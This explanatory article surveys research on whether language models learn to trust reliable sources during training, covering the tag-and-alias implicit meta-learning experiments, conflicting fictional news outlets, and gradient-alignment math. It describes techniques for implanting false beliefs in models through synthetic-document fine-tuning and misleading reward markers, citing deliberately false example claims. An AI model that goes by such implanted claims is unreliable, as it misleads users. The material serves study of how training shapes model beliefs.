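# Source reliability and what language models learn from their training text

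## How training turns text into what a model treats as true

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text, its training corpus, which includes sources of very unequal quality, such as encyclopedia articles, news reports, advertisements, novels and anonymous message boards. The model absorbs claims about the world from these sources along with grammar and style. Since 2023, a small body of research has examined whether a claim's origin affects how strongly a model absorbs it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result, that a model can learn which markers accompany useful text and then absorb new claims more strongly when they carry those markers.

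### Training on the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the start of a passage, a model computes a probability for every token that could follow. Training measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the actual next token as a loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If a document reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.7. If the document reads "Rome" instead and the model gave "Rome" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

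A model's output depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, write one such update, on a passage *c*, as

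θ′ = θ − η ∇L(c, θ)

Here θ is the parameters before the step and θ′ is the parameters after it. L is the loss on the passage, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, developers average the gradient over a batch of passages before each step, and they take many steps.

Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a developer runs this procedure over a broad corpus, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Most experiments on source reliability use fine-tuning because it is far cheaper and lets researchers decide exactly which claims appear in the training text and how often.

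The loss formula has no term for truth. A document with a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome produces a gradient as any other document does, and usually a larger one, because the model initially gives "Rome" a low probability. After enough training steps on that sentence, the model will complete it with "Rome". But the loss on that sentence does not directly reward any particular answer to questions about trains to the tower or the view from the top, so the model's answers to those questions may or may not place the tower in Rome.

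### Internalization

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this wider effect "internalizing" a statement. A model internalizes a statement to the degree that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. In their example, a model is trained on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and then asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower. It has internalized the statement more if it suggests traveling to Rome than if it suggests Paris.

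A model can internalize a claim only partly, and apply it inconsistently. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), a study of methods for changing single facts in a model, uses the same false claim about the tower and examines what a model writes about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park next to it. A passage that places the park in Rome and, a sentence later, describes it as an attraction in Paris fails the study's consistency check. Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that they have no formal definition of internalization and use a set of tasks as a proxy. Most of the literature does the same, so the choice of task in an experiment matters a good deal.

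A language model can learn to state a fact and still often fail to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts that the models had mostly not known before. The models then correctly answered 97% to nearly 100% of questions that asked for the facts directly, but only 5% to 18% of questions that required using two of the facts in sequence. For example, a model that had learned that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3 might be asked which drug targets the gene active in the embryo. The information was still inside the models, since accuracy rose by a factor of two to six when the researchers copied a model's internal representation of the question's subject from one layer of the network to another.

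Even direct recall can depend on wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned a small model on the capitals of invented countries, always using sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then gave the right capital 99.5% of the time when prompted with "The capital of X is", but never when prompted with "- Capital of X:". Quadrupling the amount of training left recall with the second prompt at zero. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn a fact. Correct recall is also weak evidence that the model will use the fact.

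Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed a more demanding standard, belief depth, in *Believe It or Not*. A model should apply a claim to tasks where it is only indirectly relevant and hold to it when challenged, and its internal activity on the claim should resemble its activity on things it learned in the ordinary way. The researchers implanted claims through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Implanted claims often shaped answers of this kind.

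The same study shows that different tests can give conflicting results. A model fine-tuned on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the false law, it correctly identified the law as an error. It is hard to say from these results whether the model "believes" the claim. Researchers in this area use the word loosely. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that when they write that a model believes a fact, they mean it behaves as if it does.

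### Reading a claim and training on it

A claim can reach a model through its prompt or its training data. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies with a request. Processing it doesn't change the model's parameters, so a claim in the prompt affects answers only while that text remains in the model's input. Training on a claim does change the parameters, so the claim can affect later answers even when the source document isn't in the prompt.

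Models generally use information in the prompt more flexibly than information learned in training. Zhang and colleagues tested a model with one billion parameters on questions about short passages. It answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt and 47.3% after a single update step on the passage. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could pick a fictional celebrity's name when given the description, using one-line statements that put the name first. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same data. The gap was smaller when the facts were part of a larger set of related statements, some of which supported the reversed version.

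Models also handle qualifications attached to a claim differently in training than in a prompt. For *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that presented fabricated claims and repeatedly warned that they were false. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Models recognized the claims as false when the documents were in the prompt. After fine-tuning on the documents, a large model treated the claims as true in 88.6% of its answers, up from 2.5%. A note about a text's source, like a warning, should affect how much weight the text's claims get. A model that handles such a note sensibly in a prompt may still learn the claims without the note when it is trained on the text.

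Training also tends to leave a claim more firmly in place than a prompt does. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in an unmodified model's prompt, the model sometimes affirmed it but nearly always named the prompt as the source. A model fine-tuned on documents about the same fact stated it as its own knowledge. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the implanted claims over several turns. Models that had the claim only from a prompt often stopped asserting it, while fine-tuned models mostly kept asserting it unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. What a model states and how it acts can still differ when the influence comes from a prompt. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that long stretches of debate or reading shifted models' stated views without a matching shift in their actions, and sometimes the reverse.

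### Learning that changes later learning

In the update formula, each step depends on both the passage and the parameters θ before the step, so two models with different training histories can learn different things from the same sentence. Learning in which earlier training changes the effect of later training is called meta-learning.

The capitals experiment by Jang and colleagues is a clear example, though it concerns wording, not sources. They compared the model described above with another that first saw facts about other countries in five formats, including questions, commands and lines of dialogue. Both models then had identical training on the new capitals, in plain sentences only. The model first trained on five formats supplied the capital after "- Capital of X:" 97.7% of the time, against zero for the other, although neither had seen that format before. A third model's first stage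 used a single format, "Capital of A: B", and paired every country with some other country's capital, so it cannot have helped by teaching the model correct capitals. This model then averaged 68% accuracy over two unfamiliar formats, compared with about 1% for the model that had seen only sentences.

Engineers sometimes produce meta-learning on purpose. The standard method, MAML, dates from 2017 and uses two nested loops. The inner loop takes an ordinary update step on one example. The outer loop then adjusts the starting parameters so that, after such a step, the model does well on a different example from the same task. Repeating this over many tasks yields starting parameters from which a little training improves the model a lot. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that ordinary training can reach a similar starting point without anyone writing an outer loop, which is what "implicit" means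 in their title.

The effect has had three names, which can make the literature hard to search. A workshop paper, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023), called it "out-of-context meta-learning". A longer version later that year, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), changed the name to "meta-out-of-context learning". "Out-of-context" meant that the statements a model had learned from were not in the context of the question it was answering. The phrase was also meant to distinguish the effect from in-context learning, the established term for picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but readers still found it confusing. In a July 2024 post about the final paper, Krasheninnikov recalls, as an example of the confusion, that the conference NeurIPS rejected the work although every reviewer had voted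 to accept it. The 2024 version at another conference, ICML, used only the name "implicit meta-learning", and later papers such as *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) have adopted it.

The older phrase, "out-of-context", is still used, but with a broader meaning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) had already adopted it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context. This definition covers much more than source reliability.

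### Two meanings of "reliable"

A source can be reliable in the sense that its statements agree with the rest of the corpus, or in the sense that they agree with the facts. A source can be reliable in one sense but not the other. Everyday usage doesn't distinguish between the two, which does little harm for many topics.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1934, and 100 documents in a training corpus give the year. A travel website printed 1931 by mistake and 89 other sites copied it, while the remaining ten documents draw on the city archive and give 1934. The travel website agrees with 89 of the other 99 documents, and each archive-based document agrees with only nine. Judged by agreement with the rest of the corpus, the travel website is therefore much more reliable, even though its date is wrong. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting the corpus, whether or not the corpus is accurate.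 If nothing else in the text distinguishes the documents, the model reaches its lowest loss by giving 1931 a probability of about 90%. A model that had learned to favor whichever source best predicts other documents would favor the travel website.

In their experiments on implicit meta-learning, Krasheninnikov and colleagues use "reliable" in this first sense. They count a statement as true if it is consistent with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. Their example is Wikipedia and the anonymous message board 4chan, which rank the same under both meanings. They warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings are widespread enough to look consistent.

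How often what a model treats as true is actually true depends on the kind of errors in its training text. Independent mistakes tend to differ from one another, so no single wrong answer appears very often, while a shared mistake is as consistent as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) provides some evidence from small models. When errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time, and models with 26 million or fewer did no better than chance on the study's main corpus. When the errors in the main corpora followed a coherent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the truth. Models did prefer the correct answers to one false rule that was constructed differently, and it remains unclear from the study which properties of a rule make the difference. Even the preference found with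 random errors is modest, and it gives little reason to expect that training on a mixed corpus will by itself distinguish accurate sources from sources that merely agree with each other.

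## Experiments in which models learn to trust a tagged source

In 2023, two research groups tested whether a language model can learn from its training text which sources to trust. Both built artificial datasets in which they controlled how often each source agreed with the rest of the data. In both experiments, a "reliable" source is one that often agrees with the rest of the data.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings to stand for their sources. Berglund and colleagues invented two news outlets that contradicted each other, and their model mostly repeated the claims of whichever outlet had the better record.

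### Famous people under random names

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started from a public database of 2.23 million notable people who lived between 3500 BC and 2018. They kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers, because the experiment only works with people the model already has information about. They wrote six questions about each person, asking for their gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality.

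They then replaced the names with aliases, which are random five-character strings. "When was Cleopatra born?" might become "When was xohtu born?" A model that has learned a good deal about Cleopatra can't use that knowledge here unless it connects "xohtu" with her.

A definition supplies that connection. It consists of a define tag, an alias and a name. The define tag is a random string of six characters that stands for the source of the definition. The researchers avoided the English word "define" so that the model could not draw on what it had learned about definitions in pretraining. Each run of the experiment uses two tags. If they are "kdrowp" and "ujmeix", the definition of Cleopatra's alias could read "kdrowp xohtu Cleopatra".

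The researchers chose questions whose answers depend on who the person is. A model can give the date when someone announced the iPhone 4s without knowing whom the alias stands for, so the definition would not help. They also gave dates before 1900 only as centuries and dates from 1900 to 1999 only as decades, because an exact date can reveal who the person is. "20 July 356 BC" identifies Alexander the Great almost as well as his name does, since no other famous person has that birthday. The researchers say they are not sure that blurring the dates was necessary.

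In an imaginary run of the experiment, the alias "zamqo" stands for Charles Darwin. The researchers randomly assign 70% of the people to the first stage of training and hold back the rest, including Darwin.

### Stage 1: one tag is always right and the other always wrong

The main experiments use a model with 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. In stage 1, the researchers fine-tune it on definitions and questions together, making 20 passes over the data. This is meant to give the model evidence of how reliable each of the two tags is. "Zamqo" doesn't appear in this stage.

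The definitions for a thousand people begin with "kdrowp", and all are correct. For example, the training data includes "kdrowp xohtu Cleopatra" and five of the six questions about xohtu, with answers that fit Cleopatra. The sixth question is kept for testing. The definitions for another thousand people begin with "ujmeix", and all name the wrong person. For example, the data might include "ujmeix pelda Socrates", with questions and answers about pelda that describe Queen Victoria.

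Two smaller groups serve as comparisons. One has aliases and questions but no definitions, and the other has questions that use people's real names.

Every definition and every question is a separate training example, so the model never has a definition in its context when it predicts an answer. If training on "kdrowp xohtu Cleopatra" helps the model answer a question about xohtu, it must do so by changing the model's parameters.

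In this stage, internalizing the definitions marked "kdrowp" lowers the model's loss on the questions. Once the model treats xohtu as Cleopatra, it can use what it already knows about her to predict the answers about xohtu. But treating pelda as Socrates makes the answers about pelda harder to predict.

### Stage 2: new definitions and no questions

In stage 2, the researchers continue training the same model for ten passes on new definitions only. The alias zamqo first appears here, in the line "kdrowp zamqo Charles Darwin". Other new aliases get the other tag, as in "ujmeix bivre Marie Curie". This time definitions with either tag are correct, so when the researchers later ask about bivre, they expect answers that fit Curie.

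With these invented strings, the four main groups look like this:

| Stage | Definition in the training data | Questions in the training data | Person the questions describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | kdrowp xohtu Cleopatra | Five about xohtu | Cleopatra |
| 1 | ujmeix pelda Socrates | Five about pelda | Queen Victoria |
| 2 | kdrowp zamqo Charles Darwin | None | Charles Darwin, in the test only |
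| 2 | ujmeix bivre Marie Curie | None | Marie Curie, in the test only |

In the test after stage 2, the model gets all six questions about zamqo, including "When was zamqo born?", whose correct answer is the 19th century. It also gets a type of question not seen in training, such as "What is the name of zamqo?"

A second run could be identical except that zamqo's definition carries the tag "ujmeix". The definition would still be true, the model would still see it ten times, and the test questions would still contain no tag. The tags are random strings, so neither means anything to a model that has not been through stage 1. Nothing in stage 2 favors one tag over the other, because its data contains no questions that a definition could help to predict. If the model answers questions about Darwin better in the first run than in the second, the difference must come from what stage 1 did to its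 parameters.

The training loss on definitions was practically identical for the two tags, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues could rule out the simpler explanation that the model memorizes one kind of definition better than the other. Any difference between the two kinds lies in what else the model does with the information, which is what internalization means here.

The difference could arise during training, if Stage 1 changes how much the model learns from a definition, or when the model answers, if Stage 1 changes which stored definitions it uses. The design can't distinguish between the two. In the standard setup, a probe of the model's internal activity while it answered found no trace of the tag, which is evidence against at least the simplest version of the second possibility.

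### What the model learned

Krasheninnikov and colleagues scored the answers by exact match, the share of questions where the model's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers. They ran the experiment 20 times, with new random aliases, new tags and a new division of the people each time. They plotted the main scores as curves, with 95% confidence intervals that are often too narrow to see.

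In stage 1, the model did best on the held-back questions about aliases with right definitions, somewhat worse on aliases with no definition, and slightly worse still on aliases with wrong ones. The last difference shows that the model absorbed some of the false definitions, even though they conflicted with the questions in the same training data and their tag had never accompanied a true definition. The researchers conclude that usefulness for predicting other examples can't be the only reason a model internalizes a statement.

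After stage 2, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases like zamqo, whose definitions carried the reliable tag, than about aliases like bivre. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this result implicit meta-learning.

Exact match on the six questions is a fairly blunt measure because many of them are easy to guess. The question about gender has only two common answers, and the questions about region and occupation have a limited number. The model scored well above zero even on aliases that never appeared in the training text.

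The gap was much wider when the researchers asked the model whom an alias stood for. They worded the question four ways, asking for the alias's name, what it meant, what it stood for and who it was, and the model did better with the reliable tag on all four. This is probably partly because guessing rarely works when there are thousands of possible names. The result makes it less likely that the effect is a quirk of the six question types, because the model had not practiced naming anyone in either stage.

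The model had seen five facts about pelda that fitted Queen Victoria, and a definition that said pelda was Socrates. In the naming test, it never answered that pelda was Victoria, and its accuracy at naming the person described by the questions was zero in every test of such aliases. The model could learn facts about an alias from the questions, which helped it answer further questions, but it did not infer a name from them.

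Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried stage 2 definitions with a new tag, which had no track record because it was absent from stage 1. If stage 1 teaches a model to rely on one tag and discount another, definitions with the new tag should do worse than those with the reliable tag and better than those with the unreliable one. But on one test the new tag beat the reliable one, and the researchers have no explanation for it. Much of the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags may come from the model learning to discount the tag that was always wrong, and little from learning to favor the one that was always right. A single anomalous test can't settle that, but because of it, the difference between the two familiar tags is much better established than any advantage of a good record over no record.

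Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested how much of the effect ordinary English could produce. They skipped stage 1 and trained a model on new definitions that used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model named people more accurately for the "is" definitions than for the "is not" definitions, but it did no better on questions about their attributes, such as the country where they lived. Stage 1 training with meaningless tags produced a gap on both kinds of test.

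### When the record is imperfect

No real source is right every time, so the researchers also varied how closely each tag tracked the truth in stage 1. They set a fraction α, between 0.5 and 1, of "kdrowp" definitions to agree with the questions and the same fraction of "ujmeix" definitions to disagree with them. At α = 1, the experiment is the one already described. At α = 0.5, half the definitions with each tag are right, so the tags carry no information about which definitions to trust.

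At α = 0.5, the model ignored the tags. It internalized definitions more when they fitted the questions, as it should if the questions are its only evidence. The gap in internalization between the tags widened as α rose.

At 0.95, one in 20 definitions with the reliable tag was wrong, but the tag still influenced the model more than the evidence about the individual definition did. For example, "kdrowp fulce Mozart" could be a false definition with the reliable tag, where the five questions about fulce described someone else. "ujmeix drano Galileo" could be one of the rare true definitions with the unreliable tag, where all five questions about drano fitted Galileo. When the researchers asked whom the aliases stood for, they found that the model had internalized false definitions like the first more than true definitions like the second.

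This makes some statistical sense. If a source is right 95% of the time, its claims are good evidence, and the model had shown no ability to work back from facts to names anyway. But the training data included five relevant facts for each alias, and these did not stop the model from absorbing the error. If the same thing happens with real text, models could learn a reliable source's occasional mistakes more readily than an unreliable source's occasional truths.

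### Word order and other variations

The effect depends heavily on the order of the parts of the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. On the naming test, they found implicit meta-learning only when the name came last, as in "kdrowp zamqo Charles Darwin" or "zamqo kdrowp Charles Darwin".

A known weakness called the reversal curse explains the results for the three orders in which the name comes before the alias. Language models trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. A model trained on "Charles Darwin zamqo" learns to continue Darwin's name with the alias, but the test requires it to go from the alias to the person, which it has not learned to do.

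The reversal curse doesn't account for the result with the remaining order (alias, name, tag), because there the alias comes before the name. A model that reads from left to right predicts the name before it reaches the tag, so the tag can't affect the loss on the name. That may be why the effect vanished on the naming test. It can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker but statistically clear effect remained on the six ordinary questions. One of the name-first orders (name, alias, tag) also showed an apparent gap on those questions, but its scores were falling during stage 2, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different cause.

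Real documents can name the source before a claim, as in a masthead or a web address, or after it, as in "according to the police". The word-order results suggest that a source named after the claim would have much less influence, although none of these experiments has shown this with ordinary prose.

Other changes mattered less. The experiment also worked when the tag introduced a phrase of the form "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra" instead of a bare string. The gap between the tags was about as large when the researchers mixed all the data and trained on it in one stage instead of two. Mixed training is more like pretraining, where developers don't teach the model which sources to trust before showing it new claims. But it provides weaker evidence, because the two sets of examples may interact in ways that are hard to trace. When the researchers varied the batch size in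 this one-stage version, the effect weakened as batches grew, which bears on the gradient alignment explanation.

A second dataset, with 6,900 books, films and other creative works in place of people, gave similar results over 30 runs, though the gap on the ordinary questions was smaller. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to harder questions, such as who published a work or what its cinematographer's first name was.

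In another version of the experiment, the definition came directly before the question in both training and testing. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, even for aliases that did not appear in training. This is in-context learning, and the result is expected. It shows that the task is easy when the tag and the question are together in the model's context.

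### Model size and other kinds of network

The effect appears in Pythia models from about one billion parameters upward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in the larger models of GPT-Neo, another open family, and in Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. On the creative works, where the questions were harder, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also list T5-3B, which has a different design in which one part reads the input and another writes the output, as a successful replication, but the detailed results are less convincing. For the famous people, the stage 1 difference between right and wrong definitions was barely visible. For the creative works, neither that difference nor the stage 2 effect appeared. When the researchers trained T5-3B on everything at once, a gap between the tags seemed to appear, but accuracy fell during training, and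 they say it is unclear what was happening.

The limit of about a billion parameters applies to questions that rely on knowledge from pretraining. To test whether that knowledge is essential, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on a task that doesn't require it. Each alias stood for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition might read "kdrowp xohtu 42", and a question would list eight numbers and ask whether xohtu's number was among them. There were 8,000 aliases, and those in stage 1 had 12 questions each, half with the answer "yes".

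Over 50 runs, the reliable tag again did better. The effect was weak but far too consistent to be chance. With more training questions for each alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions then no longer made any difference in either stage, apparently because the model could work out each number from the questions alone. This suggests that a model may learn to distinguish sources only when their statements supply information that is hard to learn from the rest of the data.

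The last variation uses images instead of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained an image classifier with 28.6 million parameters on pictures made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A three-by-three grid of digits served as an alias. Each cell also had a hidden label, and the nine labels together corresponded to the famous person. In a definition, a row of black and white squares along the top of the picture served as the tag, and the network had to give all nine labels. In a question, a border marked one of the digits, and the network had to give only that digit's label.

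The network performed much better on questions about grids whose definitions had carried the reliable pattern, as long as the training data contained at least 50 pairs of grids and labels. The gap grew with the number of pairs. The effect therefore requires neither a language model nor language. In all these tasks, though, short definitions with a clear marker are useful for a matching set of questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether implicit meta-learning can be formally distinguished from more ordinary forms of generalization.

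### Two news sources that disagree

In the tag experiment, each alias has only one definition, so a new claim never contradicts another. Real sources often contradict each other. Berglund and colleagues gave a model two conflicting accounts of the same thing and recorded which one it repeated.

Researchers studied whether a language model could learn facts about itself from its training text. Much of what people write about any AI system is outdated, mistaken or dishonest, so a model would need a way to tell which accounts to trust. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Both outlets described every chatbot, but they always disagreed about what it did. For instance, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, while BusinessNews reports that it answers every question incorrectly.

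For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, each of which agreed with one outlet or the other. These served the same purpose as the questions in the tag experiment. Berglund and colleagues define an outlet's reliability as the proportion of these descriptions that match its own. They set the reliability of TechNews at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and BusinessNews was right in the remaining cases. They randomized which outlet was right about each chatbot.

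The other 20 chatbots were for testing, and the model saw only the two conflicting reports about each. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked it what each of these chatbots did and counted how often the answer matched TechNews. They used the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and repeated the fine-tuning five times at each level.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews | Standard deviation over five runs |
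|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 10% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 25% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 7 points |

The bottom row is a control. Because the two outlets are equally reliable, the model should side with each about half the time. The observed 60% could be chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots, or the model may already have favored an outlet called TechNews on the subject of chatbots, since outlet names, unlike random tags, have meanings. Either way, a lean of this size is far too small to explain the other rows.

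When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model sided with it more often than that. A model that reproduced the odds in its training data would have sided with it in about 75% of its answers. Even a slight preference for TechNews could explain the difference, because if a model always gives its most probable answer, a slight preference for one outlet will decide nearly every case.

The experiment tested only whether the model could recall a chatbot's description, which is much easier than acting on it. Berglund and colleagues also tried to combine source reliability with their main experiment, in which a model has to behave as the described chatbot would, for example by replying in German. The early results were inconclusive, and the team did not pursue them.

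This experiment also shows less clearly than the tag experiment that a source's record changed what the model learned from new text. All the descriptions were in a single dataset, so the model was learning about the test chatbots while it was learning which outlet to follow. It may have stored both reports equally well and favored one only when it had to answer. The experiment does show that a model can infer from scattered examples which of two named sources is more reliable, and apply this to subjects on which it has no other evidence. *Out-of-Context Abduction* interprets both experiments as a model inferring a source's reliability from its consequences, which fits the explanation by hidden sources.

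### Later evidence

Both experiments used artificial data and models from 2023 or earlier. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toy datasets and say that an important next step is to test on the kind of data that real language models train on. One run of the tag experiment takes about six hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating it with a newer model would take little compute. But no other group seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment.

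*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, November 2026) describes the most closely related experiment. Jia and Wu fine-tuned three open models with eight or nine billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the high number to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of a set of common-sense questions. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it on 12% to 16%. The word in the note hardly mattered, since the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward".

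Jia and Wu also varied how often the note marked the correct option in training. On a set of science questions, a model trained with notes that were right half the time followed misleading notes in 5.3% of cases, while a model trained with notes that were always right followed them in 94.6%. The trend matches the tag experiment and confirms that more recent models readily learn how reliable a marker has been, even when it had no prior meaning. The earlier work has no counterpart to their result on arithmetic problems, where models trained with perfectly reliable notes got only 32% to 41% right once the notes were removed, compared with 81% to 87% for models trained with notes that were right half the time.

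But the note in this study is part of the question, so the model can read it while answering. The study therefore shows how models come to use a marker in a prompt. It does not test the distinctive claim of the tag experiment, that the marker changes what a model learns from later training text. There is some evidence against a large effect of this kind in more natural text. Slocum and colleagues found that making realistic training documents look more or less credible barely changed how strongly a model absorbed their claims.

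## The gradient alignment explanation

There is no settled explanation for why a tag affects how strongly a model internalizes a definition. In their July 2024 post, Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote that they were still unsure and listed three candidates. Gradient alignment, the candidate with the most mathematics behind it, is the degree to which training on two examples changes the model's parameters in the same direction. On this hypothesis, stage 1 of the tag experiment leaves the model in a state where an update on a definition with the reliable tag improves its answers to questions about the same alias more than an update on a definition with the unreliable tag does.

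### How a step on a definition changes the answer to a question

Take the definition "kdrowp zamqo Charles Darwin" and the question "When was zamqo born?" with its answer, the 19th century. Let *d* be the gradient of the loss on the definition and *q* the gradient of the loss on the question. Training on the definition moves the parameters from θ to θ − η*d*, where η is the learning rate. The same step changes the loss on the question. If the step is small,

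L(question, θ − η*d*) ≈ L(question, θ) − η (*d* · *q*)

The inner product *d* · *q* is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The step on the definition lowers the loss on the question if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

The inner product also equals the length of *d* times the length of *q* times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

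Suppose *d* has length 2, *q* has length 5 and the learning rate is 0.01. If the cosine is 0.3 for a definition with the reliable tag, the inner product is 3 and one step lowers the question's loss by 0.03. If the cosine is 0.1 for the unreliable tag, the loss falls by only 0.01. After ten such steps, assuming the gradients stay the same, a loss that started at 2.0 would be 1.7 with the reliable tag and 1.9 with the unreliable tag. The model's probability for the correct answer would rise from 13.5% to 18.3% in the first case and to 15.0% in the second.

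By the same formula, the step lowers the definition's own loss by η times the squared length of *d*, which is 0.04 for both tags in this example. A model can therefore memorize two definitions equally fast even though one lowers the question's loss three times as much as the other. This is consistent with the nearly identical training losses in the tag experiment.

### What two steps in a row do to the inner product

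The training loss contains no inner products between gradients, so something else must produce the alignment. One possibility is that it is a side effect of taking gradient steps one after another. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives this effect to explain why some simple meta-learning methods succeed.

Consider two batches of training examples whose gradients at the starting parameters are g₁ and g₂. The model takes a step on batch 1 and then a step on batch 2. By the second step the parameters have moved by −ηg₁, so the gradient of batch 2 is no longer exactly g₂. The correction depends on H₂, the matrix of second derivatives of batch 2's loss, which gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. To a good approximation the new gradient is g₂ − ηH₂g₁, and the two steps together move the parameters by

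−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term would be η²H₁g₂. Training data usually comes in random order, so the average of the two cases is what matters:

−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

By the product rule of calculus, H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ is the gradient of g₁ · g₂. The average movement is therefore

−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

The η term lowers the loss on both batches, as one joint step would. The η² term moves the parameters in the direction that increases the inner product of the two gradients.

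A model with one parameter is enough to check this. Suppose the losses are ½(θ − 1)² and θ², and training starts at θ = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients there are 2 and 6. Stepping on the first loss and then the second leads to 2.24, and the opposite order leads to 2.26, for an average of 2.25. One step on the sum of the losses leads to 2.2. The formula gives exactly this difference of 0.05. The inner product of the gradients is 5.63 at 2.25 and 5.28 at 2.2, so it is higher after the separate steps than after the joint step. It falls from 12 in both cases because the losses fall.

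In this example, the two gradients always point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The separate steps kept the inner product higher by keeping the gradients longer. With more parameters, the same term can also turn the gradients toward each other, but the derivation doesn't determine how much of the increase comes from direction and how much from length.

The gradient alignment term is why ordinary training is compared with MAML, a meta-learning method with two nested loops. Nichol and colleagues found the same term in the expansion of MAML, where its weight relative to the part that lowers the loss is four times as large as in ordinary training. Ordinary training thus does a weak version of what MAML is designed to do. The term's relative weight grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, but the approximation holds only while their product is small.

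The batches in this derivation also differ from those in the tag experiment. Nichol and colleagues drew both batches from the same task before moving to another. In stage 1, definitions and questions about thousands of people are shuffled together, so the term acts on the inner product between mixed batches. The hypothesis must also assume that the term mostly benefits pairs with the reliable tag. This doesn't follow from the algebra, but it is plausible because only the definitions with the reliable tag agree with their questions in stage 1.

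### The penalty that comes with small batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared ordinary training with an idealized path made of infinitely small steps. They studied plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure described so far, in which each step uses the gradient of one small batch, or minibatch. They proved that, averaged over the order of the batches, one pass over the data stays close to the idealized path for a slightly different loss:

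L + (η/4) × (the average squared length of the minibatch gradients)

Nobody writes the added part into the training code, so it is called implicit regularization. It can be split in two. If ḡ is the gradient over the full dataset and gₖ is the gradient of minibatch k, the added part equals

(η/4)‖ḡ‖² + (η/4) × (the average of ‖gₖ − ḡ‖²)

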